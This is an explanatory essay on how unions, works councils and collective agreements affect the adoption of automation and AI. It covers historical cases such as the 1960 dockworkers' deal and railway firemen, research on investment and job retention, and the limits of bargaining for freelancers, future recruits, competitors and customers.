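In 1960, Pacific coast dockworkers traded many of their work rules for money and job security. Their union, the ILWU (separate from the East Coast's ILA), had rules setting minimum crew sizes, capping the weight of each load and requiring dockworkers to handle some cargo twice. The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement let employers drop many of these rules and bring in machinery. In return, employers paid about $29 million over five and a half years for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. They also promised not to lay off fully registered dockworkers, but made no such promise to less senior workers.

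The deal gave senior members a share of the savings and let many of them retire early. But the union had agreed on the sum before shipping containers transformed the ports. It was like a union accepting payment to give up a ban on AI when AI costs €40, before the price falls to €10. Containers also let companies move packing and unpacking to inland warehouses, and a dispute over who should do that work contributed to a strike of more than four months in 1971–72. East and Gulf Coast employers could offer the ILA a similar deal when its ban on AI clerical work comes up for renegotiation in 2030.

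American railway firemen kept their limit for longer. Firemen tended the boilers on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives don't need anyone to do this, but in 1937 the railways agreed to keep firemen on most of them. The unions argued that a second person in the cab could watch for hazards and take over if the driver fell ill. The railways called the practice "featherbedding", meaning paying people for work that nobody needed.

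By the early 1960s the railways were determined to end the rule, and the unions were ready to strike. In 1963 Congress sent the dispute to compulsory arbitration. The arbitrators let the railways eliminate up to 90% of firemen's positions on freight and yard diesels, although firemen with long service could stay until they retired or left. In 1972 the two sides agreed to phase out most of the remaining jobs in the same way.

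The rule held for 26 years and then gave way mainly because the government intervened. That was long enough to protect a fireman who was 40 in 1937 for the rest of his career, but it would not have protected his son for a full career on the railway.

A clause that requires a person to review every AI decision could be lost in the same way. If the software improves until reviewers hardly ever find a mistake, employers will say that the job is as unnecessary as a fireman's on a diesel locomotive. The union's best defence would be a record of the mistakes that reviewers have caught.

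### How higher wages can speed up automation

Unions usually spend more time negotiating pay than technology, and higher pay makes automation more attractive. If a union raises the cost of labour in the example from €100 to €120, the firm saves €80 by automating instead of €60, so the charge needed to stop it also rises to €80. An AI system that costs €110, which was more expensive than labour at the old wage, now saves the firm €10.

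The strength of this effect depends on how much unions raise wages. *Collective Bargaining, Unions, and the Wage Structure* (Jäger, Naidu and Schoefer, 2025) compares 18 advanced economies and finds that the effects of bargaining coverage on pay vary considerably between countries.

The best direct evidence comes from Norway. In *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, Kostøl and Svarstad (2023) used data on every Norwegian workplace from 2000 to 2014. They relied on changes in the tax treatment of union members, which made membership more or less attractive for reasons unrelated to technology. Simply comparing workplaces with many and few union members could mislead, because people may join a union when they fear for their jobs.

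Researchers have found that unions raise the pay of routine workers, whose jobs are easiest to automate, relative to their colleagues' pay. This makes employers want relatively fewer routine workers. But unions also affect the number of routine workers in ways that pay doesn't explain. This gives some support to theories in which a union bargains over jobs as well as wages and gets a firm to employ more people than it would choose at that wage.

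A union that wins a large pay rise for its most replaceable members but no limit on automation might therefore shorten their careers. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since some members may prefer ten well-paid years to fifteen badly paid ones. *Globalisation and union opposition to technological change* (Lommerud, Meland and Straume, 2006) argues that unions have good reason to oppose labour-saving technology when they value jobs much more than pay and when demand for labour is inelastic, meaning that firms employ few extra people when labour becomes cheaper.

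### Do unions scare off investment?

Economists have long worried that unions discourage firms from buying new technology. According to the "hold-up" argument, a firm that has paid for a machine can't get its money back, so workers can demand a share of what the machine earns when they negotiate wages. A firm that expects this will buy fewer machines.

Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), in *Labor in the Boardroom*, set out a formal version in two stages. The firm buys equipment first and bargains over wages afterwards. If it can't recover any of the equipment's cost, the least that an investment must earn is

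required revenue = cost of the equipment ÷ (1 − workers' share)

If workers will capture 20% of the extra revenue, a €1 million machine has to bring in €1.25 million for the firm to break even. If they will capture half, it has to bring in €2 million. In the second case, the firm would not buy a machine that would bring in €1.5 million, although the firm and its workers could have shared a gain of €500,000.

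Worker representatives can also slow a purchase down by insisting on consultation, and a firm might miss its chance while the talks go on.

There are two main replies. First, workers who have a say in investment, not just wages, may push for more of it, because better equipment gives them more to bargain over later. Second, worker representatives can help technology work. Belloc, Burdin and Landini (2023), in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice*, point out that staff often know things managers need to introduce a new system, but may keep quiet if they think the firm will use the information to cut jobs. For example, a receptionist who knows which half of her job a chatbot could do has little reason to mention it unless the firm has promised to keep her on.

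#### Workers on company boards

Jäger and colleagues used a German reform to test the hold-up argument. Until August 1994, every German stock corporation had to give workers at least a third of the seats on its supervisory board, which appoints the managers and takes part in large investment decisions. The reform dropped the rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. As a result, some companies had worker directors only because they had incorporated slightly earlier than similar companies. As a check, Jäger and colleagues made the same comparison between older and newer companies of a type that the reform didn't affect.

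Companies with worker directors had 40–50% more fixed capital, such as buildings and machinery, whereas hold-up predicts they would have less. Their wages were only an estimated 0.5–1.2% higher, so workers don't seem to have used their board seats to take a much larger share of the returns. In the published version, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) write more cautiously that worker directors "if anything" increase investment.

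Worker directors with a third of the seats cannot outvote the shareholders, and they don't negotiate pay. Unions do, so they might deter investment even if worker directors don't. Jäger and colleagues note that some studies found that unionised firms invest less, while others found no difference.

### Do workplaces with representatives use less technology?

The widest evidence on robots and software comes from Belloc and colleagues, who analysed a 2019 survey of more than 20,000 European workplaces with at least ten employees. About a quarter had a union, a works council or a similar body. After accounting for differences such as size, industry and country, they found that these workplaces were 1.4 percentage points more likely to use robots and 3.8 points more likely to use data analytics than those without one. The difference in robot use is small in absolute terms, but only about 7% of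 all the workplaces used robots.

The evidence fits better with the idea that representatives help firms to use technology than with the idea that firms were automating to escape troublesome unions. The link was no stronger where there had been more strikes. It largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much influence representatives had over training, working time and the organisation of work, and for how the firm shared information.

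Firms inclined to adopt new technology may also be more likely to have employee representatives. To separate this from the effect of representation, Belloc and colleagues studied Italy, where workers gain the right to set up a representative body once a firm has more than 15 employees. A firm with 16 employees should otherwise be much like one with 15. Representation increased investment in advanced digital tools by 6 percentage points and had no clear effect on robots. It also increased training, with no sign that it changed hiring or departures. The results vary with the statistical method and provide little evidence about large firms.

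*Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?* (Genz, Bellmann and Matthes, 2018) reports a less favourable result. It used a 2016 survey in which German employers rated how well equipped they were with digital technology, on a scale from 1 to 10. Among 3,529 workplaces that saw some use for the technology, those with a works council scored about 5.8, compared with 6.1 for similar workplaces without one. The gap slightly reversed where everyone did physically demanding work. Works councils may be more willing to accept machines that lift heavy boxes than machines that read invoices, but the reversal is too small to be strong evidence of this.

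Genz and colleagues draw no causal conclusions, partly because workers might elect a council when they hear that new technology is coming. In *Areas of conflict and the role of works councils*, Stettes reports that a later German survey found no significant difference between firms with and without works councils in the number of digital technologies they use.

None of these differences is large. If works councils and unions seriously obstructed technology, the effect should be easier to find in the data.

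The type of technology may matter more than the amount. Using data from Britain and Norway, Bryson and Dale-Olsen found strong support for the idea that local bargaining encourages new products. In their model, unions prefer new products to new processes that save labour. A bank's union might welcome an AI feature that attracts customers but resist one that answers complaints in place of staff.

Representation may also increase digital monitoring. Burdin and co-authors, using legal size thresholds as the Italian study did, found that employers with representative bodies were more likely to use it, possibly because employers who find it harder to discipline people informally want better records. Representatives might still limit what employers can do with the data, so more monitoring doesn't have to mean harsher treatment.

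### Who keeps a job when the robots arrive

The strongest evidence that representation changes the terms of automation also comes from Germany. *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* (Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker, 2025) followed 17,721 production workers in 718 plants. About half worked in plants that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. The study matched each of these workers with a similar worker in a plant without robots, in the same industry and with the same works council status.

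In plants with a works council, the arrival of robots made existing workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay at the plant. This is a substantial difference, since about 12% of workers left within three years on average. There was no such improvement in plants without a works council.

Some workers benefited more than others:

- Workers aged 55 and over were about 2 points more likely to have a job anywhere if their plant had a works council. Younger workers who left usually found new jobs without much trouble.
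- Workers in routine manual jobs earned about 3.5% more than they would have without a council, because the council prevented pay cuts.
- Workers in places where employers could easily find replacements gained the most job security. Where labour was scarce, firms kept their staff with or without a council.

Training helps explain how the plants kept people. Before the robots came, the share of staff who received training was about 5 percentage points higher in plants with a works council than in plants without one. The gap grew to almost 15 points during the installation and then shrank. A worker who expects to keep her job also has more reason to learn how to run the new machine.

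Findeisen and colleagues explain their findings with much the same logic as the model above. A works council makes it more expensive to displace people, which acts as a charge on automation. This should deter firms from projects that save little, such as replacing a €100 worker with a €95 robot, but not from those that save a lot. As the theory predicts, plants with councils had larger productivity gains after installing robots, and more of their robots were the large, powerful kind that must operate inside a cage. These comparisons cover only about 200 plants and cannot establish cause and effect. The theory also implies that some plants with councils should have decided against robots, but the researchers found no sign that councils made adoption less likely.

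#### Who pays for the protection

Part of the burden seems to fall on people who have not yet been hired. Findeisen and colleagues found that plants with works councils hired significantly fewer new workers around the time the robots arrived, while total employment changed about as much as at plants without them. *Unions and Automation Risk* reports a similar pattern for unions. Automation can lead firms to hire more junior and unskilled production workers, but the presence of a union cancels out the increase.

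Robots had a comparable effect across Germany. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that new jobs in services fully offset the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. Existing workers tended to stay with their employer and take on new tasks, while young people entering the labour market bore most of the burden. The job losses were concentrated in regions where few workers belonged to unions.

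The threat of automation can also weaken workers, even if no robot is ever installed. Byambasuren (2025), in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power*, found that exposure to robots gave employers more power over routine workers in parts of East Germany with weaker unions. If a manager can credibly threaten to replace a worker with a machine, the worker may accept lower pay to keep the job. An AI clause that banned such replacement or imposed a high charge on it would make the threat less believable, so it might raise wages even at a firm with no plans to automate.

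### What the first surveys of AI show

Much less research exists on AI itself. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes the role of worker voice in AI adoption as "largely unstudied".

*The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026) is the most detailed survey so far. It draws on interviews with managers at 385 German companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, and with works council members at more than half of them. The share of companies that regularly use AI rose from 50% to 62%, and the number with a specific agreement on AI rose from four to 31, still a small minority. Only 160 companies took part in both years, so some of the change may be due to differences between the companies surveyed each year.

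Managers who saw productivity gains from AI also said what they had done with them, and could give several answers:

| Use of the gains | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| Better products and fewer errors | 82% |
| Less overtime | 70% |
| More challenging jobs | 68% |
| Less intense work | 47% |
| Fewer staff | 40% |

Krzywdzinski and Wotschack conclude that it is wrong to equate productivity gains with job cuts. But two in five is a large share for a technology that many of these firms had only recently introduced, and managers have some reason to play down job cuts. Every company in the survey had a works council, so the figures can't show how job cuts compare with those at companies without one.

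The survey suggests that having a works council isn't enough. Some managers involve the council regularly and substantively. Others don't, and they end up in disputes over how long a pilot project may last, whether the council can bring in outside experts, and what happens to the data.

A second study, *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026), covers far more people but doesn't measure union representation. It used interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, mostly from the first half of 2024. About 12% used generative AI in their jobs. People in occupations suited to AI were more likely to use it, and the link was stronger among those who had a say in decisions at work. This resembles the finding that representation is associated with more digital technology. But workers can have a say in decisions without a union negotiating for them.

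Henseke found no clear effect of AI on which tasks people did. The interviews took place when the tools were much weaker than they are now, so this result may be out of date.

### From robots and cranes to AI

A union can see when a robot or crane arrives and count the people who used to do the work. AI can be harder to notice because it can arrive in an update to existing software, or staff can start using it on their own. More than half of German employees use AI at work, mostly without their employer having formally introduced it, according to ZEW's *Employees Use AI*. An agreement can't easily charge a firm for automation that its managers don't know about. If 30 analysts each use a chatbot to finish their reports in half the time, the firm might not replace the next ten who leave.

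The affected workers also differ. Findeisen and colleagues studied factory workers, many of whom did routine manual jobs, while generative AI is best suited to office and professional work, where unions are often weaker. *Labor Unions and AI Investment*, by Park, Lee and colleagues, argues that AI raises different concerns for workers because it can automate non-routine and cognitive tasks, and that unions may respond to it differently than they did to earlier technologies.

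The German results also depend on works councils' legal powers, which give managers a reason to cooperate on retraining. An American union without a job guarantee has much less to offer or withhold, so a contract alone is not enough reason to expect its members to be 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs.

The hold-up argument probably applies less to AI than to robots. An employer that pays for AI by the month can cancel if wage talks go badly, so it has little to lose by trying the software. Unions are therefore less likely to deter investment in AI, but they also have less power over a firm after it has adopted the technology. A firm that builds its own system, or reorganises a whole department around one, is closer to the position of a factory owner who has already bought robots.

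Price may be the biggest difference between port automation and AI. A crane is expensive and lasts for decades, so a port and a union can estimate the savings before they divide them. AI can get cheaper within a few years, so a charge that stops automation in the first year of a four-year contract may be too small to stop it by the third. Unions could respond by tying charges to wages, as the actors did, or by insisting on the right to reopen the clause when the technology changes.

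The conflict between current and future workers seems likely to carry over from industrial robots to AI. Retraining and job guarantees protect people who already have jobs, while the people an employer would otherwise have hired have no vote on the agreement.

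## Who and what do negotiated limits fail to reach?

Negotiated limits on AI do not reach competitors that never signed an agreement, people whom a firm decides not to hire, or most freelancers. Even in a workplace with an agreement, the limits can fail to cover a tool that nobody notices or one that its developer changes halfway through the contract. Because a union bargains for its members, it may have little reason to object to AI that harms customers. Legally extending an agreement to firms that did not sign it could bind competitors, and staffing minimums could protect future recruits, but both measures might raise prices for customers.

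### Freelancers and competition law

Nearly nine in ten American employees have no union contract, so most of their employers can introduce AI without negotiating. Those employees can still legally form a union and bargain for a contract. Freelancers often can't, because the law generally treats each of them as a separate business, and businesses that agree on prices can break competition law.

Suppose a publisher wants AI pictures in the style of 12 freelance illustrators, who all want the same fee per picture. If they jointly refuse to accept less, American antitrust law might treat them as a price-fixing cartel. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Shield for Independent Worker Action Gains Momentum* (2023) reports that hundreds of lawsuits have accused contractors of illegal collective action. The publisher could also refuse to negotiate, because federal labour law gives contractors no right to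 strike or bargain collectively, as *Avenues for Gig Worker Collective Action After Jinetes* explains.

A case about jockeys in Puerto Rico has made the American law less certain. When the jockeys refused to race in a dispute over their terms, the racetrack's owner and an association of horse owners sued them. A district court ruled against the jockeys because they were independent contractors. In 2022 a federal appeals court reversed, holding that the antitrust exemption for labour disputes protected them (Justia's *Confederacion Hipica de Puerto Rico v. Confederacion de Jinetes Puertorriqueños, Inc* (2022)). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

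The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, took a similar view in January 2025. Its commissioners voted 3–2 for a policy of not challenging contractors who bargain together over pay and conditions (FTC, 2025). The *Enforcement Policy Statement on Exemption of Protected Labor Activity by Workers* does not bind private companies, so the publisher could still sue. The Federalist Society's *Parting Shots* argues that the policy contradicts Supreme Court decisions that denied the exemption to independent fishermen and stitching workers. An illustrator who licenses finished pictures might look more like a fisherman selling his catch than a jockey paid to ride.

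European freelancers have clearer protection. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Union competition law to collective agreements* (2022) cover people who work alone and rely mainly on their own labour. The Commission considers their agreements on working conditions to be outside the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements if they meet any of these conditions:

- They earn at least half their work income from one client, averaged over one or two years.
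- They do the same or similar work alongside the client's employees.
- They work through a digital labour platform.

Other freelancers get a weaker promise that the Commission will not intervene. It applies, for example, when the client has at least ten staff or more than €2 million in annual turnover. It also applies to authors and performers who bargain under national laws based on the EU's Copyright Directive, though authors of computer programs cannot use this route. The 12 illustrators could therefore probably negotiate a fee together.

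A ban on AI pictures would be riskier for them than a fee. The guidelines cover pay, hours, safety and similar matters but do not mention AI, and a publisher could argue that a ban goes beyond working conditions. The guidelines also do not require the publisher to negotiate.

The U.S. Congress could remove the doubt by adding contractors to the exemption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed the jockeys' exemption in court, arguing that it would disrupt markets and harm consumers. For now, American freelancers may get more reliable protection from laws that give individuals rights, such as California's rule against vague replica clauses.

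### People a firm never hires

A promise not to lay anyone off because of AI does not require a firm to keep recruiting. Suppose an accountancy firm with 200 junior staff makes this promise in a four-year contract. If 15% of them leave each year and the firm replaces none of them, it will have cut nearly half the jobs, leaving about 104, by the end of the contract without breaking its promise.

American payroll data are consistent with firms cutting jobs in this way. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. From November 2022 to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI. In the other three-fifths it grew by about 10%. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than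 if it had kept pace:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 0.19

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young people came from hiring, which a guarantee against layoffs would not have affected. The rate at which young people left or lost exposed jobs fell, at least as much as it did in less exposed jobs.

It is less clear how much of this AI caused. The employment gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations roughly halves, from 18 to 9 percentage points, when the researchers account for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Responding to an earlier version of the study, Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the AI explanation flawed, and they and other researchers found that the groups' employment had begun to diverge before ChatGPT. In favor of the AI explanation, the gap has kept growing,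 from 15% in July 2025, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive patterns and do not claim to have measured AI's effect.

The French evidence is similarly uncertain. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, finds an apparent slowdown in young people's employment but says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect. It also warns that firms sometimes blame AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons. Genre and Parpais report that firms in a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 businesses in early 2026 expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years.

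Canadian studies conflict on how AI has affected employment. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, whether or not jobs were exposed to AI. A later study by the agency found little evidence that AI had caused the fall in youth hiring, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). *The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) found the most job-market weakness among teenagers, who seldom hold the office jobs that AI affects most. But the Bank of Canada found that unemployed people had more trouble getting into highly exposed occupations, although workers left or lost jobs at about the same rate regardless of exposure.

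These researchers disagree about AI's role, but several found that the problem is weak hiring. Royer and Tapp attribute more than 89% of the recent rise in Canadian youth unemployment to it. A union that wants to protect young people therefore needs a clause on recruitment. It could ask the accountancy firm to hire at least one trainee for every two juniors who leave, or negotiate a minimum staff size, as Hollywood's writers did for television series.

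Current members would have to give up something, perhaps part of a pay rise, to win such a clause for people who cannot yet vote in the union. They have some reason to do so, because a union without recruits eventually runs out of members. The employer's strongest objection is that trainees need useful work. If AI does everything a junior accountant used to do, a hiring quota could leave trainees with jobs but little useful work, like the firemen who were kept on diesel locomotives after there were no fires to tend.

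### Competitors that did not sign

An agreement can also fail because customers move to a firm that it doesn't bind. Imagine that the payroll firms in one country process 100,000 payslips a month. Members of the employers' association process 80,000 of them and have agreed that a clerk will check each one, which brings the cost to €5 a payslip. One clerk can check 500 payslips a month. A rival outside the association relies on AI alone and spends €3 a payslip. It charges less, so each year it takes 10% of the other firms' remaining business.

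| | At the start | After three years, no extension | After three years, with extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payslips at firms that signed | 80,000 | 58,320 | 80,000 |
| Payslips at the rival | 20,000 | 41,680 | 20,000 |
| Rival's cost per payslip | €3 | €3 | €5 |
| Clerks at firms that signed | 160 | 117 | 160 |
| Clerks at the rival | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Without extension, 43 clerks' jobs disappear even though every firm that signed has kept its promise. Extending the agreement means the rival must also pay clerks to check its payslips. This removes its cost advantage, and customers are then assumed to stay where they are.

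Customers would pay more, because nobody could offer them the cheaper service. They might also avoid the rule by buying the AI software and running their own payroll. An extended payroll agreement would not cover a furniture shop that did this, because the shop would not be a payroll firm.

In the United States, a collective agreement can't be legally extended to firms that haven't signed it, and unions have traditionally put pressure on those firms by denying them skilled workers. SAG-AFTRA, for example, can keep its members and their digital replicas out of non-union films. But a company that makes a whole film with synthetic performers doesn't need SAG-AFTRA's members. Firms that did sign might still keep some customers by offering better quality, such as when their clerks catch mistakes that AI misses.

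### The companies that build the AI

A hospital can promise its nurses that software will not score their tone of voice, but the company that sells the software has promised them nothing. The company might add the scoring in an update, use the nurses' recorded calls to train its next model, or refuse to explain how the product works. If the hospital doesn't know about a change, it can't warn the union.

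The best remedy is to require the employer to put the union's terms into its contract with the supplier. The nurses' agreement could require the hospital to buy only from suppliers that give notice of new features, leave them switched off until the hospital approves them, and let an outside expert inspect the system. The union would then hold the hospital responsible, and the hospital could hold the supplier responsible.

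This works best for large buyers. A national hospital chain might get special terms, but a dental practice with nine staff will probably have to accept the standard ones. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that firms building applications often depend on a few large companies for models and computing power, so the dental practice's supplier may have no control over the underlying model either. Openly available models give buyers more choice, and a practice that runs one on its own computers can decide when to update it.

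### AI use that workers cannot detect

Workers cannot complain about a breach they don't know about. In an early 2025 survey that Equitable Growth describes, 17% of American employees were not sure whether technology monitored their performance. In an OECD survey, 90% of American managers said their firms used software to manage workers in some way. The two surveys differ in their questions and respondents, but they suggest that some workers are unaware of the systems that manage them.

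Even a thorough audit could miss the simplest breaches. Suppose an agreement requires managers, not software, to choose who loses their job. A manager who has to cut two people pastes her team's appraisals into a chatbot on her own phone, follows its advice and writes up the reasons herself. The company's records would show that she made the decision.

A union could ask the company to ban managers from putting staff data into unapproved tools, but that ban would be just as hard to enforce. The union may do better to negotiate rules that require managers to give reasons for their decisions. If the manager had to defend her choice at a hearing, with evidence from each person's work, it would matter less whether a chatbot had suggested it. A manager who had copied the chatbot's answer might struggle to explain why the person who trained three colleagues ranked seventh.

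### Contracts that last longer than the technology

AI can change a lot during one contract. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a set of software engineering tests on which AI scores rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. If a programmers' union had signed a three-year contract in 2023 and left out job protection because AI could barely fix a bug, it would have regretted that choice with about two years left on the contract. Hollywood's current contracts last until 2030.

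One remedy is a "reopener", a clause that lets either side renegotiate one part of the contract before the rest expires. The programmers could have had the right to reopen the AI terms every year, or whenever the company introduced a tool that did a task listed in their job descriptions. But if the promise not to strike still applies during those talks, the union may have little to bargain with. The employer could also use the reopener to seek weaker terms.

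Long contracts help workers who already have strong protection, such as the dockworkers, because employers must wait longer to renegotiate it. A union with a ban should probably want a long contract, while one with only a notice clause has more reason to want a reopener.

### Customers and the public

Workers' interests often match those of the people they serve. The Kaiser nurses who objected to pressure for short calls were also defending patients who needed more time. But suppose a bank introduces AI to approve loans, and its union contract guarantees the loan officers' jobs. If the software unfairly rejects applicants from poor neighbourhoods, the contract does nothing for them. The union might object on principle, but under American law the bank could probably refuse to bargain over its lending criteria.

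Workers' interests sometimes conflict with those of the public. A police union might oppose software that searches body-camera footage for misconduct, although the public could benefit from it. Call-centre agents have good reason to want a rule that stops managers from using recordings to punish them, but that rule could also protect an agent who insults customers. In the customer-support study mentioned earlier, AI assistance made agents faster and improved their interactions with customers, so a union that banned it might leave customers with worse service.

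Competition law can stop workers and employers from settling a dispute at customers' expense, at least in the most obvious cases. The European Commission's guidelines would let self-employed drivers and ride-hailing platforms agree that drivers will receive at least €10 a ride, but would not protect an agreement among the platforms to charge passengers at least €10. Passengers might still pay more under the pay agreement, because the platforms could pass on the cost.

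Negotiators could also invite outsiders into the discussion. A hospital's joint committee on AI might include two patients' representatives, who could object if managers wanted a faulty tool or staff wanted to block a useful one. But the representatives could not enforce the agreement, and the union and the hospital could stop inviting them. Protection for the bank's loan applicants would have to come from regulators and the courts.

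### Does bargaining delay useful AI?

Employers object that limits slow technology that would help everyone, including workers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* cites an experiment with 453 professionals in which ChatGPT cut the time spent on writing tasks by 40% and raised the quality of the work by 18%. It also cites research showing that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster in sales and employment. If AI caused that growth, a union that blocks AI could leave its own members with fewer jobs. But successful firms may have more money to spend on AI, and the gains were concentrated among larger firms.

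Workplaces with employee representatives do not generally use less technology, which weakens the objection to bargaining as a whole. It has more force against particular clauses. A ban gives up all of a tool's benefits, while consultation only delays them, and may prevent mistakes. Consultation pays for itself if

chance of a serious fault × chance that staff spot it × cost of the fault > savings lost through delay

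Suppose a tool would save an insurer €50,000 a month, so delaying it for a two-month consultation costs €100,000. If one tool in ten has a fault that would cost €1.5 million, and staff would spot it two times out of three, consultation avoids an average loss of €100,000 per tool and the insurer breaks even. The insurer would lose money by consulting for two months on a tool that books meeting rooms, where little can go wrong, but could gain a lot by consulting on one that rejects claims.

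The calculation leaves out people outside the firm. If a hospital spends four months discussing software that detects strokes on brain scans, some patients may suffer harm that the software would have prevented. Negotiators can reduce this risk by allowing a trial during talks, as the dockworkers' contract does for about a month. The hospital could run the software alongside its usual checks, so that patients benefit when it detects a stroke and staff can record its mistakes.
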